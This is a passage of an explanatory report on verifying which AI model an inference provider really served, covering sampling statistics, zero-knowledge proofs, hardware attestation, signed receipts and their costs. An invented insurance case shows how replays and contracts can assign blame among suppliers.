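The two sides now agree on everything up to step 700,000 but give different results for the next step. They reveal the inputs to that step and the weights it uses, which the referee checks against the published commitment. The referee does one small calculation and rejects whichever side got it wrong. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round.

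The method works if at least one side is honest. Two hosts that make the same substitution will never disagree, so the referee will have nothing to examine.

Rounding is a problem here too. If two honest parties use different GPUs, their results may first differ by a harmless rounding error in the first layer, and the search will lead the referee to it. Verde, a 2025 system for refereed delegation, therefore includes a library of operations that give reproducible results. This library causes the 58–98% slowdown shown in the earlier table.

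### How many answers to check

A checker doesn't have to re-run every answer. If a host cheats on a fraction p of its answers, a random check misses the cheating with probability 1 − p. All of k independent checks miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching at least one bad answer is

$$P_{\text{detect}} = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For p = 5% and k = 90, (0.95)^90 is about 0.0099, so the chance of detection is 99%. Smaller frauds need more checks:

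| Share of answers that are bad | Checks for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

The formula does not include the total number of answers, so ninety checks work about as well for a service with a billion answers as for one with 100,000. A large service therefore needs only a tiny fraction of its answers checked. But the host must commit to each answer and its fingerprint before learning which ones the checker will pick. Otherwise it could prepare honest evidence for those answers alone.

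The formula also assumes that a check always detects a bad answer. If it detects only half of them, p is effectively halved, and catching someone who cheats on 5% of answers takes 182 checks instead of 90.

Cankaya uses the formula to estimate how much hardware an auditor would need to check a large service without using GPUs. Suppose the auditor picks 50 batches of 64 requests each, with 6,000 tokens per request, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Re-running all 3,200 requests in a day would occupy about three server processors, or at least 30 with the extra work of imitating a GPU's rounding. If 0.1% of the records were false, the auditor would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

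That figure depends on the 3,200 requests being independent, and they may not be. A host normally runs a whole batch on one model, so a host that cheats will often do so for all 64 requests in a batch. The auditor then has only 50 independent checks, and the chance of detection falls to about 5%. Picking single requests from many batches would avoid this, although an exact re-run still has to recreate each request's original batch size.

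### Opening random parts of one computation

Sampling can also reduce the work of checking a single answer. In a scheme by Anchuri and colleagues, the supplier saves every intermediate number, puts them all in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The checker picks one of the output numbers at random. The supplier reveals the input numbers and weights that produced it, with hashes to show that they belong to the published commitments, and the checker recomputes it. The checker then picks one of those inputs and repeats the test one layer earlier, continuing back to the customer's prompt.

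The team first considered testing unconnected numbers at random. Similar models differ mainly in their later layers, so many of these tests would have checked numbers that differ little between models. A path of connected numbers crosses every layer and ends at the prompt, which the supplier cannot change.

The method is extremely fast. On the same computer, with Llama 2 7B:

| | Path sampling | zkLLM |
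|---|---|---|
| Time to prove | 5.8 ms to commit, plus 0.007 ms for each opening | 388 s |
| Time to check | 12 ms | 2.4 s |
| Proof size | 3.4 MB | 0.18 MB |

zkLLM proves every step of the computation, while a path tests only a tiny part of it. If a cheating supplier changed one number in a layer of 4,096, a random path would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the change. By the detection formula, a 99% chance would take about 18,900 paths. Changing a single number saves no computing time, so this attack is more useful for steering an answer than for cutting costs.

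To test the substitution of a whole model, Anchuri and colleagues compared the basic and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, whose weights differ by about 5%, and found differences along every path they tested. They also tried to forge intermediate numbers that would pass the check, and failed on about 3.5 million paths in their main experiment with Llama. This evidence is indirect, because they measured how far the forged numbers were from those of an honest run. A real checker does not have the honest run's numbers and can test only whether each number follows from the previous ones. They left quantized models for future work, although quantization is one of the most tempting ways to cheat.

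The proof reveals some of the weights and intermediate numbers, so the method currently suits open models best. The method also requires the checker to choose the path after the supplier has committed, and the team has not yet found a secure way to avoid this exchange.

### When the supplier can retry in private

The exchange with the verifier matters because a supplier that instead derives the sample from a hash of its commitment, as in the Fiat–Shamir method, can retry in private until the sample misses every incorrect step. For each attempt, the supplier only has to change the random salt in the commitment, without running the model again.

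With Q attempts, the chance that at least one bad proof passes is at most

$$Q\,(1-p)^k.$$

To keep this below a limit ε, the number of checks must satisfy

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(Q/\varepsilon)}{-\ln(1-p)}.$$

When a checker picks the sample, Q is 1, and catching a 5% cheat with 99% probability takes 90 checks. A proof that has to withstand $2^{64}$ private attempts needs 955 checks for the same probability. Cryptographers usually want the risk of missing a cheat to be much smaller than 1%. If the limit is $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion, the same proof needs 1,406 checks.

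Song reports that a supplier could search for a favourable sample in Lim and Yong's *Seal, Then Sample* design in 12.5 milliseconds. The design therefore takes its random numbers from an outside source.

### FlashProve-Next

Song's system, FlashProve-Next, uses a zero-knowledge proof to check a sample of the model's operations. The host runs its usual floating-point model while extra software records the inputs and outputs of each major operation. The host then commits to these records, and a separate program proves that the sampled operations were correct to within their expected rounding error. Each check starts from the inputs the host recorded.

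The system draws separate samples for processing the prompt, computing the answer and choosing the tokens. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, computing the answer is about 5% of the work. If the system drew a single combined sample, about 95% of the sampled work would be correct even if the host had used a model that costs less to run for the entire answer.

By default, FlashProve-Next makes 105 checks of each kind. This covers $2^{64}$ private attempts, but only for a host that gets at least half of one kind of work wrong. Below that threshold, there is no guarantee. Song acknowledges that a host could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer. A stricter threshold costs more:

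| Share of bad work at which the guarantee starts | Checks per answer | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

In practice, a host that faked 49% of the work would still struggle, because a single bad operation in the sample makes the proof fail, and the probability that all 105 checks miss is about $2^{-102}$. Smaller cheats are the main weakness. If 10% of one kind of work is bad, a sample misses it about once in 64,000 attempts, and a host can easily make that many attempts in private.

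FlashProve-Next has a second mode that prevents this. The customer or an auditor stores the host's commitment, then sends a random seed that determines the sample. The host gets one attempt per answer, so 51 checks of each kind would catch the same 10% cheat with 99.5% probability.

Starting each check from the host's own inputs created a loophole. Any matrix multiplied by zero gives zero, so a host could skip a layer, record zeros as the layer's inputs and outputs, and pass the check. In one test, skipping every other layer this way saved 38% of the computation, but the original accounting marked only 0.01% of the work as bad. Song now counts an operation as bad if it depends on a bad operation up to three levels earlier. Song estimates that a more elaborate version of the trick could still, in theory, save about 70% of the work on a long prompt while only about 4% counted as bad, but considers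 it too exotic to defend against. Nobody has measured how much this version would damage the answers.

In calibration with honest hosts, the system wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix operations across five models. But in an earlier test on a small model, 2,268 of 3,024 results in two operations fell outside the permitted error because PyTorch's default settings allow less precise sums. Hosts therefore have to change that default, which accounts for part of the 1.2–2.7% loss of throughput in the earlier table. Recording the numbers lowered throughput by another 1–13% on a model with 4 billion parameters.

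Proving is still slow. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the mode with an outside seed took 570 seconds on one GPU, about 103 times as long as generating the answer. The proof was 8 MiB and took 11 seconds to check. Song has also run the system on the 4-billion-parameter model, but with only six checks per answer. To reduce computation, Song suggests that hosts commit to every answer and prove at most 1% of them, chosen at random. The detection formula then applies to answers too, so a 99% chance of catching a host that cheats on 1% of them would require 459 proofs, or about 73 hours of GPU time even for Qwen3-0.6B.

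## Choosing a method for a given budget and level of trust

Proving 1% of answers costs about a hundredth as much as proving all of them, but a buyer may save more by choosing a different kind of evidence. The choice depends mainly on whom the buyer is willing to trust and whether the weights are public.

The table below grades the maturity of each method. A method is in commercial use if customers can buy it from at least one supplier today. It is piloted if someone has tried it on live services but nobody sells it as a regular product. A research prototype has working code and published measurements, but no service for customers depends on it.

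| Method | What it proves | Whom the checker must trust | Weights stay private? | Added cost | Delay | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test of an endpoint | Whether many answers fit the named model | The source of the reference answers | Yes, if an official endpoint is the reference | Hundreds of queries per audit | Until enough answers arrive | Piloted |
| Signed receipt and public log | What the supplier asserted, and that nobody changed it later | The supplier, and most of the log's witnesses | Yes | About 600 bytes per answer | Milliseconds | Receipts: commercial use. Public logs of answers: research prototype |
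| Hardware attestation with a receipt | Approved software loaded the named weights and wrote the answer | The chip maker, the protected software, and anyone with physical access | Yes | Under 11% in most tests | About two seconds to attest, then milliseconds | Commercial use, often without a hash of the weights |
| Re-running, exactly or with fingerprints | The named version gives matching numbers | The checker, who sees the weights and prompts | Only from the public | One pass over each checked text; more for an exact match | Seconds to days | Research prototype |
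| Zero-knowledge proof of sampled operations | Most of the computation matches the committed version | Nobody, apart from the source of the random seed in one mode | Yes | About 100 times generation, on a very small model | Minutes | Research prototype |
| Full zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | The committed model's integer version gives the checked tokens | Nobody, if the checking software is correct | Yes | 72–94 times the GPU time of processing the text | One to four minutes | Research prototype |

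The last grade may change soon because Attestable has announced a commercial system, though it has published only alpha results so far. Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that nobody plans to deploy FlashProve at Anthropic or any other lab.

### A budget for one million tokens

Suppose every request fills FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens, counting prompt and answer together. One million tokens then make up about 977 requests, each with its own proof. At the published rate of 110 tokens a second, the work comes to

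$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{110 \times 3{,}600} \approx 2.5 \text{ H100-hours}, \qquad 977 \times 18.78 \text{ MB} \approx 18.3 \text{ GB}.$$

The cost of the proofs depends on the rental price of an H100. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, a page that the GPU marketplace Akash updated in November, gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour and cites a market median near $3.39. The proofs cost $8.56 at the median. They would cost $5.93 at $2.35 an hour, the price of a one-year contract in March 2026 according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. They would cost $15.07 at $5.97 an hour, the price that IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists for Amazon's prepaid blocks in its October 2026 update.

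If proving takes 72 times as long as ordinary processing, the same million tokens would take about two minutes of H100 time, or 12 cents, without proofs. Fang and colleagues reported March 2026 prices of $5.00 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.05 for Qwen3.5-9B. Adding the $8.56 proving cost would multiply the Opus price by 2.7 and the Qwen price by about 170. Both comparisons are rough because the $8.56 applies to Llama 4 Maverick. A 9-billion-parameter model would probably cost about half as much to prove, and Anthropic does not publish the size of Opus.

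By default, each proof checks only one output token, so the $8.56 pays for 977 checked tokens. 孙 (2026) reports in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* that checking every reply token takes no measurable extra time, although the test is looser. In that experiment, prompts took up most of the window, and the prover processed about 39 reply tokens a second. A million reply tokens would therefore take 7.1 H100-hours and cost about $24.

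Proving fewer responses changes the budget far more than finding a cheaper GPU:

| Responses with a proof | Proofs | H100 time | Cost at $3.39 an hour | Size of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 977 | 2.5 hours | $8.56 | 18.3 GB |
| A random 1% | 10 | 93 seconds in full batches, 580 seconds one at a time | $0.09–0.55 | 188 MB |
| Disputed ones, assuming 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 58 seconds | $0.05 | 19 MB |

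The range in the second row comes from batching. A proof takes 58 seconds on its own but 9.3 seconds per proof in a batch of 24. A small customer may rarely fill a batch. Larger batches help little. Razzaq reports 123 tokens a second for a batch of 64, a size that the developers call unreliable on 80 GB cards.

The table leaves out the 39 minutes needed to commit to the weights, which cost the supplier about $2.20 and can be spread over 16 million requests. Its figures also apply only if a machine with the weights already loaded is available. A supplier that has to rent one for an hour to settle a single dispute pays $3.39 instead of five cents, so it makes sense to collect challenges and prove them together.

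A fixed percentage is a poor way to set the sample size. If a 1% sample yields only ten proofs, it has a 40% chance of catching a host that cheats on 5% of its answers, even if every bad answer fails its check. For a customer with 100 million tokens, a 1% sample yields 977 proofs, costs $8.56, and would almost certainly catch a host that cheats on 1% of its answers. Small customers should check a larger share or pool their checks with other customers of the same host.

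### Commit now, prove on demand

The cheapest policy in the table depends on keeping good records of every response. It works like this:

1. The supplier publishes a commitment to the model version before it answers any requests.
2. With each answer, the supplier sends a signed receipt containing that commitment and hashes of the exchange, and adds the receipt to a public log.
3. The customer or an auditor later picks a receipt and demands a proof by an agreed deadline.
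4. The supplier runs the committed model over the stored text on separate hardware and makes the proof.
5. The customer checks the proof against the commitment and the receipt. A late, missing or invalid proof counts as a failure.

The receipt commits the supplier to its answer before the supplier knows whether anyone will challenge it. A supplier that made proofs in advance would also have to store them. At the two cents per gigabyte per month assumed earlier for receipts, storing 18.3 GB of proofs for two years would cost $8.81, slightly more than making them.

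Until the period for challenges ends, the supplier has to keep:

- the exact text, including hidden prompts, tool results and hidden reasoning
- the sampling settings and random seed
- the weights of every retired version, with the salt and any other secret values behind its commitment
- the version of the proving software that matches each commitment

孙 reports that FlashProve holds about 232 GB of weights for Maverick in memory, and storing that much costs less than $5 a month. Privacy rules are a bigger obstacle than the cost of storage. If the supplier deletes prompts after 30 days, it cannot prove an answer after that unless the customer has kept the prompt and sends it back. The hash in the receipt would confirm that the prompt is the same, but the customer cannot supply hidden reasoning that she never saw.

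Song's design needs more storage because its proofs start from numbers the machine recorded while answering. For Qwen2.5-32B, saving just one row of 5,120 16-bit numbers per layer for each of 1,024 tokens takes about 670 MB, more than 30 times the size of a FlashProve proof. A supplier using this design has to keep these records, reproduce them exactly, or make the proof soon after answering.

Even with complete records, a supplier can substitute a cheaper model when the answer is likely to look right, because customers mostly challenge answers that look wrong. The customer should add random challenges, chosen only after the receipts are in the log. As with false receipts, the expected penalty has to exceed the savings. If customers challenge one response in 1,000 and each substitution saves five cents, the penalty for each failed proof has to be more than $50.

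A supplier could also blame a missing proof on lost data or an outage. Song has suppliers publish their deadlines, refusal rules and outages, and aims for an honest supplier to fail at most about once in a million responses, because frequent honest failures would give a cheating supplier an excuse. FlashProve has this problem if the supplier serves the ordinary 16-bit model.

Under Song's rules, a supplier can still manipulate the output by running the full computation several times with different random values of its own and sending the answer it likes best. Song treats drafting the text with a model that needs less compute as a legitimate way to speed up generation, provided the promised model checks every token and the result follows the committed sampling rule.

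Proof on demand can't stop a bad answer from arriving. 孙 points out that a customer may read malicious text before the proof exposes it, and that nobody can take back leaked information. Customers who act on an answer immediately need it checked before it reaches them.

### What each method does best

Hardware attestation can provide that check. The client can refuse to send a prompt until the machine has shown what software it runs, and this slows the service by only a few per cent. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, argues that existing chips can show that the expected model has loaded and that nobody has tampered with the code, but says that current implementations are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Song adds that this approach ties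 customers to particular confidential GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The fastest method may therefore be unavailable for many closed models.

Advocates of zero-knowledge proofs object that attestation only moves the customer's trust from the host to the chip maker, while a proof requires trust in neither. FlashProve also relies on hash functions, and Razzaq notes Anthropic's claim that these protect it against future quantum computers, which could matter for evidence that has to last decades. At present, these advantages come with a 1,024-token window and a high cost.

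A checker with the weights could re-run the whole million tokens for about 12 cents of GPU time, compared with $8.56 for the proofs. Fingerprints like those of Ong and colleagues add little data. Re-running costs more if the check must be exact. The main limitation is that the checker needs the weights, so a closed model's customers have to leave the checking to someone else.

Receipts need neither special chips nor access to the weights. A supplier can add them to an existing service with a signing key and a little storage. noze describes the log as the level of proof available in production today, so receipts are close to what companies already do. Amazon's Bedrock service leaves logging off by default, so customers should check that it is on. A receipt can be false, but it contains a specific claim that every other method can test.

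### Combinations for three buyers

Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. A receipt signed inside a protected machine and the attestation of that machine both lose their value if an attacker controls the chip, but recomputing a few of the answers elsewhere would still reveal a substitution.

The developer of a consumer application that uses DeepSeek V4 Flash through a router mainly needs to know when to change hosts. They should restrict the router to one or two hosts, save every exchange and any receipts, and run a statistical test each month. Because the weights are public, they can run the real model over the answers on a rented machine. Eight H100s, enough for a model of Maverick's size, cost about $27 an hour to rent at the median price. If the host supplies fingerprints, the same machine can also check a few hundred ordinary answers.

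A failed test might only mean that the host adds its own system prompt, but the developer does not need to prove fraud before moving to another host. An attested host is worth a small extra charge if users send private information. Zero-knowledge proofs are not worth buying here because they would probably cost many times more than the tokens.

A bank that uses a closed model through a reseller would benefit most from a receipt signed by the model's developer that includes the bank's own nonce and hashes of the exchange. A reseller that substitutes a cheaper model cannot forge that signature, and the developer has no reason to help a reseller that isn't buying its model. The reseller should sign for any changes it makes to the text. Since the platforms in Schmalbach's April survey offered no portable receipts, the bank will probably have to ask for them in the contract or buy directly from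 the developer.

This still leaves the bank trusting the developer. If the developer's hardware supports attestation, attesting to a hash of the weights reduces how much the bank has to trust it. Otherwise, an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement can re-run a random sample of the bank's requests. The contract should also require proofs on demand once the developer can offer them. Checking proofs for 459 randomly chosen answers gives a 99% chance of catching a developer that substitutes another model for 1% of answers, if every substituted answer fails the check. At FlashProve's speed, those proofs would cost $4 to $25. Proofs for a larger closed model could cost much more, but a bank can afford a sample more easily than a proof for every answer.

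**A regulator checking that a company serves an approved model** needs evidence about all of the company's traffic, since the company could run the approved model for inspectors and another one for everyone else. At approval, an auditor should match the weights to a public commitment. The company then logs a receipt for every answer, and the regulator picks a random sample after the entries are logged. Inspectors can re-run the sample in a secure facility, or ask for zero-knowledge proofs if the weights cannot leave the company. They should also send requests through ordinary customer accounts and demand evidence for those answers.

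Attestation can monitor the machines between inspections, but the regulator should not rely on it alone. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, evidence produced inside a data centre that a hostile state controls is likely to be insufficient, so outside measurements, such as power use, could help reveal hidden work. Proofs cannot reveal hidden work, because they show that the approved model ran but not that the company ran nothing else. In 孙's example, a company proves its inference while training another model. The regulator therefore also needs an inventory of the company's chips, so that it can compare the computing time they could provide with the logged work.

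## Using the evidence in a dispute between suppliers

In a dispute, the parties already have a bad answer and disagree about who should pay for it, whereas an auditor who samples answers is looking for cheating that may not exist. Verification can often show which model produced the bad answer, but that may not be enough to determine who should pay.

### An invented case

The following case and its figures are invented. An insurer uses an assistant that reads claims and approves small payments. On 3 November a customer claims $18,000 for a flooded basement. Clause 6 of the current policy covers flooding, but clause 14 excludes basements. The assistant approves the claim, and the insurer pays it the same day. The insurer notices the mistake two weeks later, when it can no longer recover the money.

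Five companies contributed to that decision. An application builder wrote the assistant's software and its hidden prompt. The software retrieved the customer's policy from a document-search service, combined the policy and the claim into a request of about 6,000 tokens, and sent it to a router. The router chose a host, which had agreed to run the 8-bit version of an open-weight model. The model's developer had published the weights and never saw the request. When the answer came back, the builder's software paid the claim automatically, as it does for every approved claim under $25,000.

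The insurer's demand for $18,000 raises five questions:

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Which model version ran? | Receipts, attestation, a re-run or a proof |
| Did anyone alter the data between suppliers? | Matching hashes from neighbouring suppliers |
| Which component caused the failure? | Replays with one component changed |
| Was that component defective? | A standard to compare it with, such as a specification or an agreed error rate |
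| Who had agreed to bear the risk? | The contracts |

Cryptography helps with the first two questions. The third needs an experiment, and no one can answer the last two from a record of the computation. The answer to the first question does not settle the last, because a host may have served the wrong model without causing the loss, or may be at fault even though it served the right one.

### Who should hold what, and what to check first

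| Party | Records it should hold |
|---|---|
| Insurer | The claim, the decision, the payment, and the policy in force that day |
| Application builder | The exact request and answer, the version of its software and hidden prompt, every retry, and the rule for automatic payment |
| Search service | The query, a hash of the file it returned, and a dated list of the files it could have returned |
| Router | The model the builder asked for, the host it chose and why, any edits, and the host's receipt |
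| Host | A signed receipt, the sampling settings and seed, the type of GPU, the batch sizes, and any attestation |
| Model developer | Signed hashes of the weights and conversation template, and its published test results |

Miller points out that public logs of attestations and code changes let an auditor check later what software ran on a given day.

The parties should work through the records in this order:

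1. Stop all routine deletion. Each party then gives the others a hash of its records before anyone reveals anything, so that the router cannot read the host's records first and adjust its own to match.
2. Settle what the right decision was. If the insurer's own claims staff disagree about clause 14, the assistant may not have made a mistake.
3. Compare hashes at each handover, starting with the answer the insurer received and working back to the policy file. The first pair that differs shows where the text changed.
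4. Compare the model commitment in the host's receipt with the contract and the developer's published hash.
5. Re-run the request on that version to test whether the receipt is true.
6. Compare the policy file with the one in force on 3 November.
7. Replay the decision with one component changed at a time.
8. Apply the contracts to the results.

The early checks take little effort, and the later ones depend on them. If the router had altered the request, for instance, re-running the builder's copy of it would test text that the host never received. Sometimes the third step reveals the cause without anyone having to examine the model, as when the host signed an answer that ended "refer to a claims handler" and the router delivered one that ended "approve".

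### Replaying the decision

In a replay, an expert runs the recorded components on the recorded inputs, changes one of them, and checks whether the outcome changes. Researchers who study failures of AI systems use the same idea. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) calls an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to change.

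The expert's first replay should change nothing, including the recorded seed, settings and batch sizes, and should produce the same approval. The commitment to a model version matters here because without it, an expert working in January would be testing whatever model the host serves then.

The model picks tokens at random, so a single replay with a changed component is weak evidence. The expert runs each arrangement 200 times with new seeds and counts the wrong approvals. The prompts for 200 runs come to 1.2 million tokens, and processing them would cost about 15 cents in GPU time at the rate calculated earlier for Llama 4 Maverick.

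Outside services are harder to replay than models. The search service's collection may have changed since November, so the expert has to use its recorded replies. But if a different model requests a document that the original never requested, there is no recorded reply, and the expert can only estimate what the service would have returned.

### The host served a quantized model

In the first variant, the host's receipt lists the 8-bit version and every hash matches. But when the expert re-runs the 8-bit weights, the results differ from the host's saved fingerprints by far more than rounding could cause. The results from a public 4-bit version of the same model match the fingerprints. The host therefore signed a false receipt and broke its contract.

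It is less clear whether this caused the payment. In the replays, the 4-bit version approves the claim in 29% of runs and the 8-bit version in 6%. The host will say that the promised version could have made the same mistake. The most favourable assumption for the host is that the 4-bit version also fails on every seed on which the 8-bit version fails. Even then, the share of the 4-bit version's failures that the promised version would have avoided is

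$$1 - \frac{0.06}{0.29} \approx 79\%.$$

So the quantization probably caused the payment. Running the 8-bit version once with the original seed would not remove the doubt, because after the two versions pick different tokens, the remaining random numbers apply to different texts, and the result is little better evidence than a new random sample.

### The router switched models

In the second variant, the builder asked for the promised model, but the router sent the request to a host that runs a smaller one. The host's receipt correctly names the smaller model, but the router put the promised model's name on both the answer and its own receipt. Re-running both models shows which receipt is true. The host's receipt also contains a hash of the request it received, which asked for the smaller model, so the router can't blame the host.

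To show whether the router or the host switched models, the builder needs the host's receipt. If the router withheld that receipt and signed for the whole exchange, the builder has to ask the host, with which it may have no contract. A re-run could still show that the promised model didn't write the answer, but not which company made the switch. The router may also reply that its terms allow another model when the promised one is busy. If they do, the same evidence shows no breach, as long as the smaller model is on the agreed list.

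Suppose the smaller model is not on the list, and the replays give it a 7% failure rate, compared with 6% for the promised model. The router broke its contract but hardly raised the risk of this mistake. The insurer can answer that the promised model rejects this claim 94% of the time, so it would probably have done so on 3 November. Both statements are true, but the router's is about overall risk and the insurer's is about one occasion. The calculation used for the quantized model shows only that the chance the promised model would have rejected the claim on that occasion is at least 14%. No number of replays can determine the exact figure, because it depends on how one pairs the random draws of two different models. The parties need a rule for such cases that the evidence cannot supply.

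### The search service returned the wrong file

In the third variant, the model receipts are correct and the re-run matches, but the search service's receipt contains the hash of the customer's 2024 policy, which had no clause 14. The model approves the claim in 97% of replays with that file and in 6% with the current policy. The wrong file caused the payment, and the model read it correctly.

Guo and colleagues distinguish introducing an error from passing one on. In their example, a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. An AI agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. In the insurer's case, the source was wrong and the reader read it correctly.

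The evidence so far doesn't show who was responsible for the wrong file. The search service may have ranked an old file above the new one, the builder's query may have left out the date of the claim, or the insurer may have uploaded its new policy a week late. The recorded query and the dated list of files can distinguish these explanations, but the hash alone can't, because it identifies the file without showing whether it was the right one. The builder's software could also have checked the policy's date against the claim's. If the contract required that check, the builder shares the blame even if someone else made the original mistake.

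### Every component ran exactly as promised

In the last variant, all the hashes match, the file is current, and an exact re-run on the promised version produces the same approval. The model overlooked clause 14, as it does in 6% of replays. The evidence confirms which model ran and rules out substitution and alteration, but it doesn't establish who was at fault. A zero-knowledge proof wouldn't establish that either, since a supplier can produce a valid proof for a wrong answer.

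Replays can still show what would have prevented the mistake. An instruction to check exclusions first might cut the failure rate to 1%, and a larger model might cut it to 2%. A human reviewer might also have caught the error. These possible fixes involve three companies. The builder wrote the prompt and chose the model, the developer trained it, and the insurer accepted automatic payments up to $25,000. Evidence that a company could have prevented the loss doesn't establish that it had a duty to do so.

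In this variant, the contracts matter more than the technical evidence, because whether the model was defective depends on the standard it is held to. A 6% failure rate on a difficult claim may be consistent with what the developer published, and a developer that gives its weights away may have promised nothing. The builder may have promised a lot, or may have sold the assistant as a source of advice that the insurer had to check.

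### When no single component is the cause

Changing one component at a time works well when only one thing went wrong. Suppose instead that two suppliers erred on the same claim. The search service returned the current policy but lost its headings, so that clause 14 no longer appeared under "Exclusions", and the host ran a 4-bit version that copes well with complete documents. The replays give these failure rates:

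| Policy text | 8-bit version | 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| With headings | 6% | 8% |
| Without headings | 9% | 71% |

Either fault alone does little harm. Restoring the headings would cut the failure rate by 63 percentage points, and restoring the 8-bit version would cut it by 62, so each supplier can truthfully say that the payment would probably not have happened if the other had done its job. The two effects add up to 125 points, although the faults together raised the rate by only 65.

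One way to divide the 65 points is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each fault adds across every possible order. Quantization adds 2 points if it comes first and 62 if it comes second, an average of 32. The missing headings add 3 points if they come first and 63 if they come second, an average of 33. The shares now add up to 65, but the near-equal split comes from the averaging rule, and a court or contract could reasonably use a different rule.

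Two faults can also hide each other. Suppose the search service returned the 2024 policy, and the router shortened the request by cutting the page where clause 14 would have appeared. If the expert supplies the current policy, the router still cuts the clause and the model still approves the payment. If the expert only stops the cutting, the model still approves because the old policy lacks the clause. An expert who tested one change at a time would therefore clear both companies. The expert has to test combinations of changes, and five suppliers give 32 combinations.

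### How well software finds the faulty component

Tracing a failure by hand is slow. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that agents can fail silently and that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. Researchers have therefore built software to analyze failed runs in which several AI agents worked on one task. The software reads the run's log and names the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong.

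*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure, built from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Among the methods tested, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step.

Accuracy has since improved. The method that Guo and colleagues published in October 2026 checks how each agent used the information it received. Across five sets of failed runs, it averaged 66.8% for the agent and 57.6% for the step, the highest averages of the eight methods they compared. Results varied widely between sets:

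| Failed runs | Origin of the errors | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, automatically generated | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Injected | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Injected | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Injected | 65.4% | 65.4% |

The first and third rows come from the same agent system, Magentic-One. The method found the step in 81% of runs with injected errors but in only 31% of runs with natural errors. Other differences between the two sets may explain part of this gap.

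*ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs made by a kind of replay. One error was inserted into each of a set of successful runs, and only those that then failed were kept, so the cause of each failure is known. But the inserted errors may look unusual, and software can learn to spot them without identifying why the run failed.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that a simple word-based classifier picked the faulty step every time on one set of 311 runs, even though it looked at each step separately and could not compare it with earlier ones. The process used to inject errors into these runs had also left the agent's written reasoning blank after the faulty step. Models trained on the runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning. On 55 natural failures from another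 benchmark, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty step 54.5% of the time, compared with 20% for the word-based classifier.

Better software may not close the remaining gap, because experts disagree too. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on 289 runs in which three experts marked every step that contributed to failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one marked 56.1%. Some disagreements arose because the experts had different ideas of how to do the task. One might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept it starting with code. The paper argues that benchmarks that accept only one answer make models look worse than they are. The models' rankings of the steps were much closer to the experts' combined ranking than chance would produce. A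 ranked list is useful to someone repairing the system, but an insurer can't determine from it whom to bill. A contract that specified how each agent should do its job would remove some of this disagreement.

These methods also cover less than a dispute requires. When a run has several decisive errors, Guo and colleagues choose the earliest. This is sensible for a benchmark, but in the insurer's case it would place the blame for the wrong file on the search service, even if the builder had promised to check the date. Their method must also select a step for every failed run, even when no agent is responsible. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. Benchmark software also reads a complete log, while suppliers in a dispute hold separate pieces of it.

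The software is cheap enough to use anyway, since Guo and colleagues estimate that analysing all 1,228 runs cost about $1.90. An expert could use such a tool to choose which replays to do first, but it identified the wrong agent in about four in ten of the hand-crafted runs, so its result should not be used to decide who pays.

### Marked prompts and layered suppliers

The Dragos study of November 2026 found failures hidden in a chain of suppliers, though they involved data handling rather than model identity. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the study's two million marked prompts exposed breaches at three providers. The prompts contained fake login details and web addresses, and anyone who used these details also revealed which route the prompt had taken.

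Knowing the route a leaked prompt took narrows the list of suppliers that could have leaked it, but may not identify the one responsible, because every supplier on the route can see the whole prompt. Investigators can narrow the list further by comparing routes that differ in one supplier, just as they can replay a decision with one component changed. If prompts leak whether they go through a router or straight to the host, the host is the likelier source.

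*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of the three hosts knew it had been breached until Dragos told it. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October.

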